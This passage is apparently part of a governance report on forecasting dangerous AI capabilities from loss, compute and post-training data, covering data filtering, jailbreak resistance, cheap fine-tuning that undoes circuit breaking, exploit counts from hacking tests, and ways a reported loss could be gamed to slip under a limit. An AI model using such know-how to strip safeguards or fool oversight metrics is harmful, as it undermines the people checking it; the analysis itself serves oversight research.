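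The study's models also all came out before developers began using large-scale RL to train reasoning models. Developers have since diverged in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, so compute would probably be a less accurate guide to how today's models rank.

The hazard depends on a model's knowledge and also on whether an attacker can get around the refusals that developers train into it. Ren and colleagues tested how well models resisted three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to do this. Resistance correlated with general ability at between −0.28 and −0.43, and with compute at between −0.09 and −0.23. If anything, more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, but the relation was weak. A forecaster can therefore use general ability to estimate roughly what hazardous knowledge a model will have, but not how easily an attacker will extract it.

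### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues showed that developers can deliberately break the link between a model's general ability and its hazardous knowledge. They trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, using about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP per run. They left most of the text on dangerous biology out of some models' training data, and this was the only important difference between the runs.

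To find that text, the researchers used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a larger open model had extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the last part. Many of these documents were harmless. The weak filter was the same for the main part, but in the last part a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept many of them. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text when training the filtered models, to keep the number of training tokens the same.

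| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Both hazard tests use WMDP questions. For the multiple-choice test, the researchers dropped questions that other models had guessed from the options alone. In the other test, they measure the model's loss on each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and count the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. Guessing gives about 25% on either test, so on the second one the strong filter removed all of the model's measurable knowledge. With more than 800 questions in each test, these differences are too large to be chance.

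A forecaster who knew the compute, the number of parameters and the general scores would have predicted about the same hazard for all three models. The average loss would hardly have helped. Suppose one token in 1,000 of a held-out set comes from text on dangerous biology, and the filter raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average rises by only 0.0005, less than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. The filter would probably make no detectable difference to the loss on a held-out set of computer code, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

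Loss on relevant text is much more informative, as the test that scores each answer separately shows. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks become informative. A developer could use this to test a checkpoint for hazardous knowledge with very little compute.

Even models with exactly the same pretraining loss can differ in hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a dangerous topic. The treated model started from the same base model as the untreated one but did much worse on the hazard tests. On multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered scores more than filtering did.

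Circuit breaking was far less durable than filtering. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also held up well when the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens from papers related to biological threats. By the 6ND formula, that fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.04% of the compute used to train the model. If a developer releases a model's weights, someone else can therefore change how hazardous it is with a tiny fraction of its training compute.

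The filter removes facts but not the ability to use them, so the filtered models answered well when the researchers put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. A filtered model with a search engine could recover some of the missing knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model.

This is strong evidence that general ability doesn't determine hazardous knowledge, because the researchers kept almost everything else the same. But the models were small, and the researchers added a lot of scientific text late in training, partly to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP score, which may have made the gap larger than usual. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because the dangerous facts in biology come from a fairly small set of documents, while hacking relies more on general programming skill, which developers don't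 want to remove.

### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organisations so they could use it to secure their software.

General capability jumped at the same time. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the model's safety report, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight of its earlier frontier models. The scores rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress. Someone who knew its AECI score in advance would therefore have had reason to expect a jump in hacking too.

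This is mildly encouraging for the third link, since the hacking ability appeared alongside a broader gain. But nobody could have predicted the size of the hacking gain from the AECI score alone. The index also includes some of Anthropic's own tests, which may measure related skills.

Forecasting the broader gain would have been harder. A straight line through the five earlier Claude losses in the previous section predicts a loss of 0.251 for April 2026, and Mythos Preview's loss was 0.250. Those five models also provide no usable way to convert loss into capability, because the last three had identical losses but different AECI scores. The available figures therefore would not have shown anything unusual. However, none of the five models dates from the 14 months before Mythos Preview, so a sudden drop in loss shortly before its release is still possible.

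Outsiders could not have used the loss anyway, because Anthropic published it in December 2026, eight months after it announced the model.

A forecast based on the company's trend would not have been reliable either. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, so the trend was right for Opus 4.7 but off by five months for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, depending on where it placed the break in the trend.

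### Autonomous work and AI research

A model that can work alone for a long time could carry out a cyberattack or speed up the development of more dangerous models. Pimpale and colleagues made one of the few forecasts in this area that outsiders can now check. They predicted scores on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (software engineering), Cybench (hacking) and RE-Bench (AI research). They first predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then converted that rating into a benchmark score. The second step tests the third link.

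The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for early 2026, discussed in the previous section, was slightly too high. The same paper predicted that agents with only basic prompting and tools would reach just 54%. The 33-point gap shows how much depends on work done after pretraining. A forecaster with only a loss curve would have to guess how much effort developers, or attackers, will put into the software around the model.

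SWE-bench scores can't rise above 100%, so they become less informative as models approach the limit. METR's time horizon has no fixed upper limit. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, evaluators measure how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

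where t is the time a human needs, β determines how steeply the model's success rate falls on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on tasks of that length. Suppose h is 27 hours and β is 0.6 (an invented value). The model then succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 2.7 hours, but it still succeeds 20% of the time on tasks of about 270 hours. Someone who needs dependable work would care most about the 80% figure, but an attacker who can tolerate many failures might care more about the 20% figure. If attempts were independent, five attempts at a 270-hour task would produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time.

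METR's first data, published in March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months, and the best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend gives a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by then, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The old trend would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, more than a year later.

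The comparison is inexact because METR changed its tasks partway through. When it revised them in January 2026, it noted that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The uncertainty for individual models was also large. The revision lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had a central estimate of 12 hours and an upper bound of 60.

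Even so, the forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four over 20 months, which is a reason not to treat a smooth trend as a safe upper limit. The SWE-bench forecast, by contrast, was slightly too high. A forecast can't be far too low when the benchmark score is near its maximum, but task length can keep growing.

Neither forecast used the loss or compute of a particular run, so forecasts like these are more useful for deciding when to prepare than for judging a model still in training.

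Time horizons also cover only part of AI research. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a program can check the answers to most of them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The ability to choose a promising research question is harder to score, and forecasters should be careful about inferring it from success at coding.

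### Abilities that no test covers

Developers can run out of tests when they most need them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research. To decide whether the model had crossed the company's safety threshold, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and they said no. Harder tests take a lot of skilled work to build. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

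Loss doesn't have this problem, since a developer can keep measuring it on the same text for as long as models keep improving. This is a large part of the case for using it as a warning. Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, a model with a much lower loss should have new abilities, including dangerous ones, even in areas where nobody has thought to test it.

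His main evidence is the series of mathematical results that began at a loss of about 0.76. This is a good example of an ability that ordinary benchmarks would have missed, because they need questions whose answers someone already knows. But it is a single example, chosen after the fact, and it concerns mathematics rather than a hazard. According to overfeed.news, he also thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would give developers a reason to watch the loss closely, but they still wouldn't know which abilities to prepare for.

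O'Brien and colleagues mention that by August 2025 OpenAI had decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without proof that the model could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI had not thought this step necessary for GPT-4, and the loss of its main models had barely changed since GPT-4, so anyone relying on loss alone would have seen no reason for extra caution.

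Because a single general measure can miss a hazard, the Frontier Model Forum also suggests that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or reasoning for a long time, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower than others on ordinary benchmarks. For example, a model that can interpret laboratory images might help a novice more than a text-only model that knows more biology.

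A sudden fall in loss, like OpenAI's in 2026, is therefore a good reason to test a model more widely before using it, but a flat loss doesn't justify testing less. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this because, as Kaplan describes it, developers would base their limits on both loss and other measurements.

OpenAI and Marin's registered forecasts for earlier runs covered loss and ordinary programming problems, so they don't show whether a developer can predict hazardous capabilities. OpenAI could test this using Pachocki's prediction about losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Before training a model that should reach that range, the company could record which hazard tests it expects the model to pass, and at what rate, then publish the forecast beside the results.

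## How reported losses can mislead

Pachocki's prediction about losses between 0.70 and 0.68 applies only to OpenAI's models when their loss is measured on OpenAI's code. Anthropic's first Claude had a loss of 0.313 in 2023 but was far less capable than the models he has in mind. A forecaster therefore has to know how a developer measured a loss before converting it into a capability. It also matters whether the developer had a reason to prefer a higher or lower figure.

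### Tokens of different lengths

In the kettle example from the first section, the model gave the word "already" a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of 2.079. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits the word into "al" and "ready". The second model gives "al" a probability of 1/8 and then gives "ready" a probability of 1. It has predicted the word as well as the first model, but its penalties are 2.079 and 0, so its average loss per token is 1.040, half the first model's.

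On the day Pachocki's post appeared, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A shared limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard, and they are right. The usual method is to divide the total penalty by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. (A byte is a unit of storage that holds one ordinary letter.)

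bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (T / B)

Here L is the loss in nats per token, T is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. The table shows an invented example in which two developers test their models on the same text.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the text | 1,000,000 bytes | 1,000,000 bytes |
| Tokens | 250,000 | 400,000 |
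| Loss per token | 0.90 nats | 0.60 nats |
| Total penalty | 225,000 nats | 240,000 nats |
| Total in bits | 324,600 | 346,200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.346 |

B's loss per token is a third lower, but A's model predicts the text about 6% better. A small bias remains, because a tokenizer could split the same text in several ways and the usual calculation counts the probability of only one split.

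Even one company may change the units it uses for loss. OpenAI plotted GPT-4's loss in bits per word in 2023, but its 2026 figures are in nats per token.

### The choice of test text

Tokenizers probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two companies' published losses. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is 3.2 times Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237. If the two models were equally good at predicting the same code, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to split it into 3.2 times as many tokens as OpenAI's, and tokenizers for large models rarely differ by nearly that much. More of the gap probably comes from differences in the code itself.

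*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by the coding-model start-up Magic, gives an idea of how much a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Magic measured four open base models in bits per byte, so differences in token length do not affect the results.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.206 |
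| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.421 | 0.415 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.695 | 0.710 |

The four models differ by only 2% on code, but every model's figure more than triples from code to worked solutions. Kimi K2 ranks ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash on code and worked solutions but behind it on research papers. Magic estimates that it can match DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, but the factor is 21 on mathematics papers and 127 on worked solutions.

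Nemotron's 9% lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on worked solutions could mean that it reasons better, or that its developer, NVIDIA, trained it on more text of that kind. Converting the loss to bits per byte doesn't show which explanation is right. A developer that tests on its own code has the same problem. Even if it keeps the test files out of training, it may train on other code by the same people, with the same libraries and conventions. Its models would then do better on the test than an equally capable model from a rival.

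The format of the text can also affect the loss. Many research papers are PDF files, and the software that extracts their text leaves characteristic line breaks and errors that a model can learn to predict. Magic therefore used different extraction software for its test sets than for its training data. Conversely, a test set in a format that the model has rarely seen can make a capable model look weak.

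The program that runs the model can also introduce errors. Magic ran the open models with two such programs on two kinds of chip, found problems with some of the setups, and asked another company, Fireworks, to check the results.

### Test text in the training data

Even a small leak of test text into the training data can make a reported loss misleadingly low. If 2% of a held-out set leaks and the model learns to predict that part almost perfectly, a loss of 0.90 falls to about 0.88. At the pace of OpenAI's models before 2026, that drop would look like ten months of progress.

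OpenAI's internal code is less likely to leak into training data than public benchmark questions, which, according to Weights & Biases, often appear in the internet text used to train models. But company code often includes open-source libraries that anyone can download, so a model may train on copies of the test code even if the test files themselves are kept out of training. Magic removed such libraries from its test code. It also removed any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data or resembled that data too closely.

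Magic could make these checks only for its own models, because it doesn't have the other developers' training data. Any leaks in that data would make those developers' models look better, so they can't explain Magic's lead.

Tests of factual knowledge are harder to protect, because a developer wants the model to have read about a subject without memorising the test document. Magic had another company's model reword the documents, but Nemotron still predicted specific numbers and phrases from some medical sources so well that Magic suspects it had memorised them.

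### Reasons to report a worse loss

A company that publishes a loss to impress people wants it to be low. Magic may have had this incentive, since its post ends by inviting readers to join the company. A limit on how low a model's loss could go would reverse the incentive, because a developer whose model was about to cross the limit would gain from reporting a higher loss.

Kaplan argues that pretraining loss would be an unreliable measure under this pressure. According to 机器之心, his reason is that neither customers nor a company's own staff directly value a low loss, so a developer can let it get worse with almost no consequences. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to make its product worse or lie, and auditors could more easily catch a lie. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese account of the post, also stresses that the loss can get worse without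 the model becoming weaker.

The distortions Kaplan describes involve the training schedule, the training objective, or a difference in format between the training and test text. He doesn't assume that developers would cheat, since each can have an honest reason. The effect could be large enough to matter. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, changing the schedule alone shifted the final loss by more than 0.02, about as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. However, their models were small and they measured loss on other text.

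Kaplan slightly overstates the contrast with capability scores. A developer can also lower an index score without harming the product, by choosing different tests or testing the model in a weaker configuration, though concealing either would come close to lying. And if a company uses a model only internally, it has no customers to disappoint. But staff who rely on the model would notice if it got worse, and they might never notice a worse pretraining loss, so he still seems basically right that making a model less capable hurts a developer more than worsening its loss.

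Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The lower bound still holds when the reported loss is artificially high, because the model is at least as good as that loss suggests. It is less reliable if test text has leaked into the training data, because the model then looks better than it is.

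In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share Kaplan's concern about distortion. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. This trick would be obvious, but they expect subtler ones exist.

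Larsen and colleagues conclude that the system would need either developers who act in good faith or competent auditors. Auditors would read the training code and datasets, and might also train the model a little more to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think people would probably notice gross cases of gaming and could then improve the standard. They also consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe), because loss is a concrete number.

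An auditor could also compare the loss with the base model's benchmark scores. A model that scores far better than the developer's earlier base models did at the same loss deserves a closer look, although a legitimate change in the training data can cause the same mismatch.

People disagree about how easily a developer could subtly distort its reported loss. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible metrics would be easier to distort, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be fairly trivial. Neither measured how easy it would be. A developer could do so by asking one team to raise a small model's loss without lowering its scores after post-training, and a second team to find out how.

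### A shared test or a single series

Pachocki lists comparison across companies as a difficulty with his proposal. Larsen and colleagues don't think this is a serious obstacle, because a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for testing all frontier developers' models. If the third party used one text in one format and reported bits per byte, most of the differences in measurement would disappear.

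The third party would still have to choose the mixture of text, and that choice can change the ranking, as it did in Magic's tests. Separate figures for each kind of text would also help here. Keeping the text secret would be harder, because if the third party sends it to a developer's servers, the developer has a copy and might train a later model on it. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, who could run the test on isolated machines inside each company. The third party could also use fresh text each time and retest the older models on it. But none of this would correct a loss that a developer had raised during training.

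Comparing each developer's models only with one another would avoid the need for a shared test. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that it's fine if figures aren't comparable across companies at first, because the relative path within a model family matters most. A developer can use the same test text for all its models, and its methods may change only gradually. But a new tokenizer would disrupt the comparison unless the developer reported bits per byte, and a new training mixture would disrupt it even if the developer did.

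### When the training objective changes

A shared test and a single developer's series both rely on models learning mainly by predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company might start training for a different objective, and that it could be unclear whether this counted as gaming the limit.

Multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one, would be a mild change. The model can still give a probability for the next token, so a third party can measure its loss in the usual way. But some of the training went into the other predictions, so a given loss may no longer correspond to the same capability.

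The loss from masked prediction would look misleadingly low beside an ordinary next-word loss, because the model fills each gap using the words on both sides. For example, guessing the missing word in "The kettle was ___ warm" is easier than guessing what follows "The kettle was".

A reported loss can also be too high. In text diffusion, one of Kaplan's examples, the model starts with a scrambled passage and cleans it up in stages. Researchers can usually calculate only an upper limit on such a model's loss, so the figure they report may be higher than the true loss.

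A shared test therefore fairly measures how well a model predicts text, provided the model can assign a probability to each next token, but it does not reliably measure capability if the training objective has changed. A single developer's series of reported losses has the same weakness, and the objective could easily change just when a forecaster wants to know whether capability has jumped. The developer could make the losses comparable by training several small models under both objectives and publishing their losses and benchmark scores. If models with equal scores had losses 0.03 apart under the two objectives, a forecaster could adjust the later figures by 0.03, provided the gap stayed the same in large models.

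This fix would fail if a developer moved some of the next-token prediction training out of pretraining. Kaplan warns that companies could include it in the RL stage. Even if a third party measured the loss carefully at the end of pretraining, the model would still have some text prediction left to learn. To catch this, an auditor would need to see the plan for every stage of training.

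## What a regulator could infer without the model

A regulator may have to judge a model that it can't run, using only the numbers its developer sends, and some numbers are much more useful than others. The five packages of information below are cumulative. The first contains roughly what current law requires, and the last contains most of what a developer's own forecasters would use. We assume for now that the developer reports honestly and keeps to its plans.

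### False alarms and misses

A regulator relying on a forecast may intervene over a model that turns out to lack the feared capability (a false alarm) or overlook one that has it (a miss). The wider the forecast error, the more false alarms the regulator has to accept to avoid misses.

Suppose a regulator wants to examine every model that will score at least 150 on a capability index, and its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ points. To catch 95% of the models that score exactly 150, it has to examine every model with a forecast above

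150 − 1.645σ

If σ is 15, the regulator has to start examining models at a forecast of about 125. Anthropic's frontier models gained 13.6 index points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, so the regulator would also be examining models 1.8 years behind the ones it cares about. If σ is 4, it can start at about 143, half a year behind.

| Package | Typical error in final loss | Typical error in index score | How far behind the regulator must look |
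|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute used and planned | 0.07 | 15 points | 1.8 years |
| 2. Raw loss curve | 0.03 to 0.06 | 15 points | 1.8 years |
| 3. Schedule, scaling fit, small-model scores | 0.01 to 0.02 | 10 to 15 points | 1.2 to 1.8 years |
| 4. Loss on a common held-out set | 0.01 to 0.02 | 10 points | 1.2 years |
| 5. Post-training plans and RL curves | 0.01 to 0.02 | 4 points | 0.5 years |

Nobody has measured how well a regulator would do, so the table gives rough estimates based on the cases in earlier sections. The loss errors are for a hypothetical run of just over 10²⁵ FLOP that follows the earlier curve with an irreducible loss of 1.70 and ends at a loss of 1.90. The table has no column for hazard because there is no common scale for measuring it.

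### Compute used and planned

With two compute readings and the planned total, a regulator can at least estimate when a run will end. If the invented run used 4 × 10²⁴ of its planned 10²⁵ FLOP in its first 20 days, it will use the remaining 6 × 10²⁴ in about 30 more days at the same rate. That gives the regulator time to ask for further information before the model is finished.

The final loss is harder to infer because the regulator doesn't know how efficient the developer's methods are. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. If the developer's methods could be up to ten times more or less efficient than those used to train the models on the regulator's curve, the final loss could be anywhere from 1.84 to 1.98.

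Falcon 180B and DeepSeek-V3 used about the same compute but scored 21 points apart on the ECI, the gap one would expect between two models if the typical error is 15 points. Knowing the release date helps a little, since DeepSeek-V3 came out 15 months later.

A regulator can draw only very coarse conclusions about hazard from compute. Older models trained with more compute generally knew more about dangerous biology, but those models covered a huge range of sizes. A regulator could reasonably expect a general-purpose model trained with a thousandth of the frontier's compute to know less virology than a frontier model, but could not use compute to rank two frontier models.

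At this stage, wasteful runs cause false alarms because they use a lot of compute for the capability they produce. A regulator can also miss capable models from efficient developers, and models for which most of the compute went into training another model, such as a small model that learns from a stronger model's outputs. It can also miss a small specialised model trained on genetic sequences, which could be hazardous in one field with very little compute.

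### The raw loss curve

The second package adds the loss so far, in the developer's own units and on the developer's own text. The regulator can extend the curve to the planned end of the run, but it doesn't know when the learning rate will fall. In the earlier 40,000-step example, extending the flat part of the curve gave a loss forecast 0.064 too high. Subtracting a typical late drop might halve that error. Without the correction, the model looks weaker than it will be, which leads to misses.

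The loss curve barely improves a regulator's forecast of capability, because the regulator can't compare it with other developers' losses. A regulator who ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together by their published losses would wrongly flag a chatbot from 2023 as a concern.

A regulator can infer more from the shape of the loss curve than from its level. If the loss has been nearly flat and then bends sharply downward, the developer has probably begun to lower the learning rate, and the run may be closer to its end than the plan implies. If the loss jumps and then improves quickly, the developer may have resumed a run that seemed to be over. A change in the training text can produce similar shapes, so either pattern is a reason to ask the developer what happened. Neither pattern reveals a narrow hazardous ability, which can appear without visibly changing the average loss.

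### The schedule, the scaling fit and small-model scores

A regulator with the third package could predict the final loss fairly well. Formulas that include the learning rate had errors of around 0.005 in tests on small models, and Marin's registered forecast for a much larger model was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Not knowing the irreducible loss adds about 0.02 to the error at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The regulator can check the scaling fit without running any models. It can leave out the largest of the small models, refit the curve and see whether the curve predicts that model's result. It should ask for every run in the series, because a developer can make a poor fit look good by omitting a few runs that don't match the curve.

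A registered forecast also lets a regulator learn from unexpected results. Suppose the hypothetical run ends at a loss of 1.87 instead of the forecast 1.90. On its scaling curve, reaching 1.87 would normally take about three times the compute. The developer may have found a better method or moved its training text closer to its test text, and the regulator can ask what caused the difference. An ordinary reporting threshold based on compute would not reveal it.

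Scores from small models give the regulator its first direct evidence on the second link, from loss to capability. Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of about 4 percentage points and a worst error of 11. The regulator could also request small models' scores on questions about dangerous biology. If small models already do better than chance and improve steadily, the finished model will probably know more.

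The regulator can't forecast an ability from small models that only guess at the answers, so it will miss abilities that first appear at a larger size. It will also get false alarms from tests that models can pass by spotting clues in the answer options. All these forecasts are for the base model, before post-training, so the error in predicting the finished model's index score stays at 10 points or more.

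### Loss on a common held-out set

If every developer measured loss on the same text and reported it per byte, a regulator could use one developer's past results to judge another's model. Ivanov's formula, which predicts scores from loss and release date, is one way to do this for open models. It accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, so its typical error is about 32% of the scores' standard deviation (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). If the standard deviation were 10 points, the error would be about 3 points.

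The error can be far larger when post-training changes. OpenAI measured all its models on one text, so its history shows what a common test can and can't reveal. Imagine a regulator in April 2025 who knows that GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and an AECI score of 127, and now learns that o3 has a loss of 0.902. Judging by loss alone, the regulator would expect a score of about 127. o3 scored 149, a miss of 22 points. At Anthropic's rate,

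22 / 13.6 ≈ 1.6 years

The regulator would have put the model 1.6 years too far back on Anthropic's trend, even with a perfectly accurate loss.

The figure of 1.6 years is imprecise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives that model an AECI score of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. If the scores of GPT-4o and o3 are about as uncertain, and their errors are independent, the gap between the two models' scores could be about 15 to 29 points, or 1.1 to 2.1 years.

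The index's scale has also changed. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, and said that the resulting shifts were well within its error bars. But the same system card gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, with an interval of 157.3 to 165.4, while the list published in December gave 169.9 to Fable 5, which is essentially the same model with added safeguards. The rate of 13.6 points a year comes from an older version of the index, and the gap of 22 points comes from the December version. If the December scale stretched all differences equally, the older rate would become about 17.3 points a year, and the gap would equal 1.3 years.

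Other rates of progress give similar answers. On Epoch AI's index, the two models are 18.3 points apart and the frontier trend that Ivanov cites is 16.6 points a year, so the gap is equivalent to 1.1 years of progress. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, so the conversion from points to years also depends on the period. The regulator's error is more than a year on any of these figures.

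Adding the release date, as Ivanov does, would help only partly. His formula adds 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. It gives the following results for OpenAI's models, with Epoch AI's scores.

| Step | Months | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 4.0 | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| o1 to o3 | 4 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Most of the formula's error came when OpenAI first used large-scale RL to train a model to reason. After that change, it was off by only about 2 points. The formula was fitted to reasoning models, so GPT-4o is an unfair test of it, though a realistic one for a regulator who has to use whatever formula exists. The loss can't reflect such a change. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

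The same regulator would have had a false alarm two months earlier. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, clearly lower than o3's, but scored 12 points lower.

### Post-training plans and RL curves

The last package contains the planned RL compute, the kinds of task, the success rates so far, and the same information and final scores for the developer's earlier models. It would have revealed the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. With it, a regulator could limit its comparisons to older models that had similar post-training to the new one.

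A line fitted to six of Anthropic's seven models from the second half of 2026 missed the seventh by 1.5 points. Forecasts made this way would usually miss by more, partly because the index scores are uncertain by several points, so 4 points seems a fair guess for the error. With enough models, a forecaster could replace the release date in a formula like Ivanov's with RL compute, since the date only stands in for such improvements. No outsider has been able to fit such a formula because developers don't publish RL compute for each model.

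The early part of an RL curve is of little use for predicting where the run will end up, because runs with very different ceilings look alike until they begin to level off. The regulator would need updates throughout the run and a new forecast whenever the developer added compute or tasks. Even then, the regulator would miss gains from better software built around the model after release.

Even with all five packages, a regulator would still be uncertain how hazardous a model is. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had almost the same AECI score, but Anthropic reached different conclusions about their risks. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, a model tries to exploit 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

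| Model | Complete exploits |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 |

Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes the model's skill at them to general improvement. A regulator who relied on the training plan would have seen no hacking tasks and missed a jump from 2 exploits to 99. General capability would have been a better guide here than the plan, though it would not have revealed the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

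Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on a virology exam with images. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project on its own. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic judged, partly on this evidence, that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Three attempts are very few, and two of them used an early version of Opus 5. But the difference that mattered for the decision appeared only when the models ran a long task, and no forecast from loss, compute or RL curves would have shown it.

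### What the law supplies

Current law provides part of the first package. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

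California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. The invented run would therefore require notification in the EU, but the resulting model would not count as a frontier model in either state. None of the three laws requires developers to report a loss curve, a scaling fit or a forecast of RL results.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve attention. Compute correlates with capability and risk, a developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it, for instance against hardware records. A threshold also excludes small developers, since only expensive runs exceed it.

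In their view, a model above the threshold should trigger notification and closer study, and the results should determine which precautions the developer takes. They don't claim that compute measures risk accurately. A typical error of 15 points is tolerable on this view, because a false alarm leads to some paperwork and a round of testing.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues against fixed compute thresholds because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Newer small models often outperform older large ones. Better data, fine-tuning and tool use can add a great deal of ability for little training compute, and a specialised biology model can be risky even if it is too small for any general threshold to catch. She also objects that nobody can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. If governments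 use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

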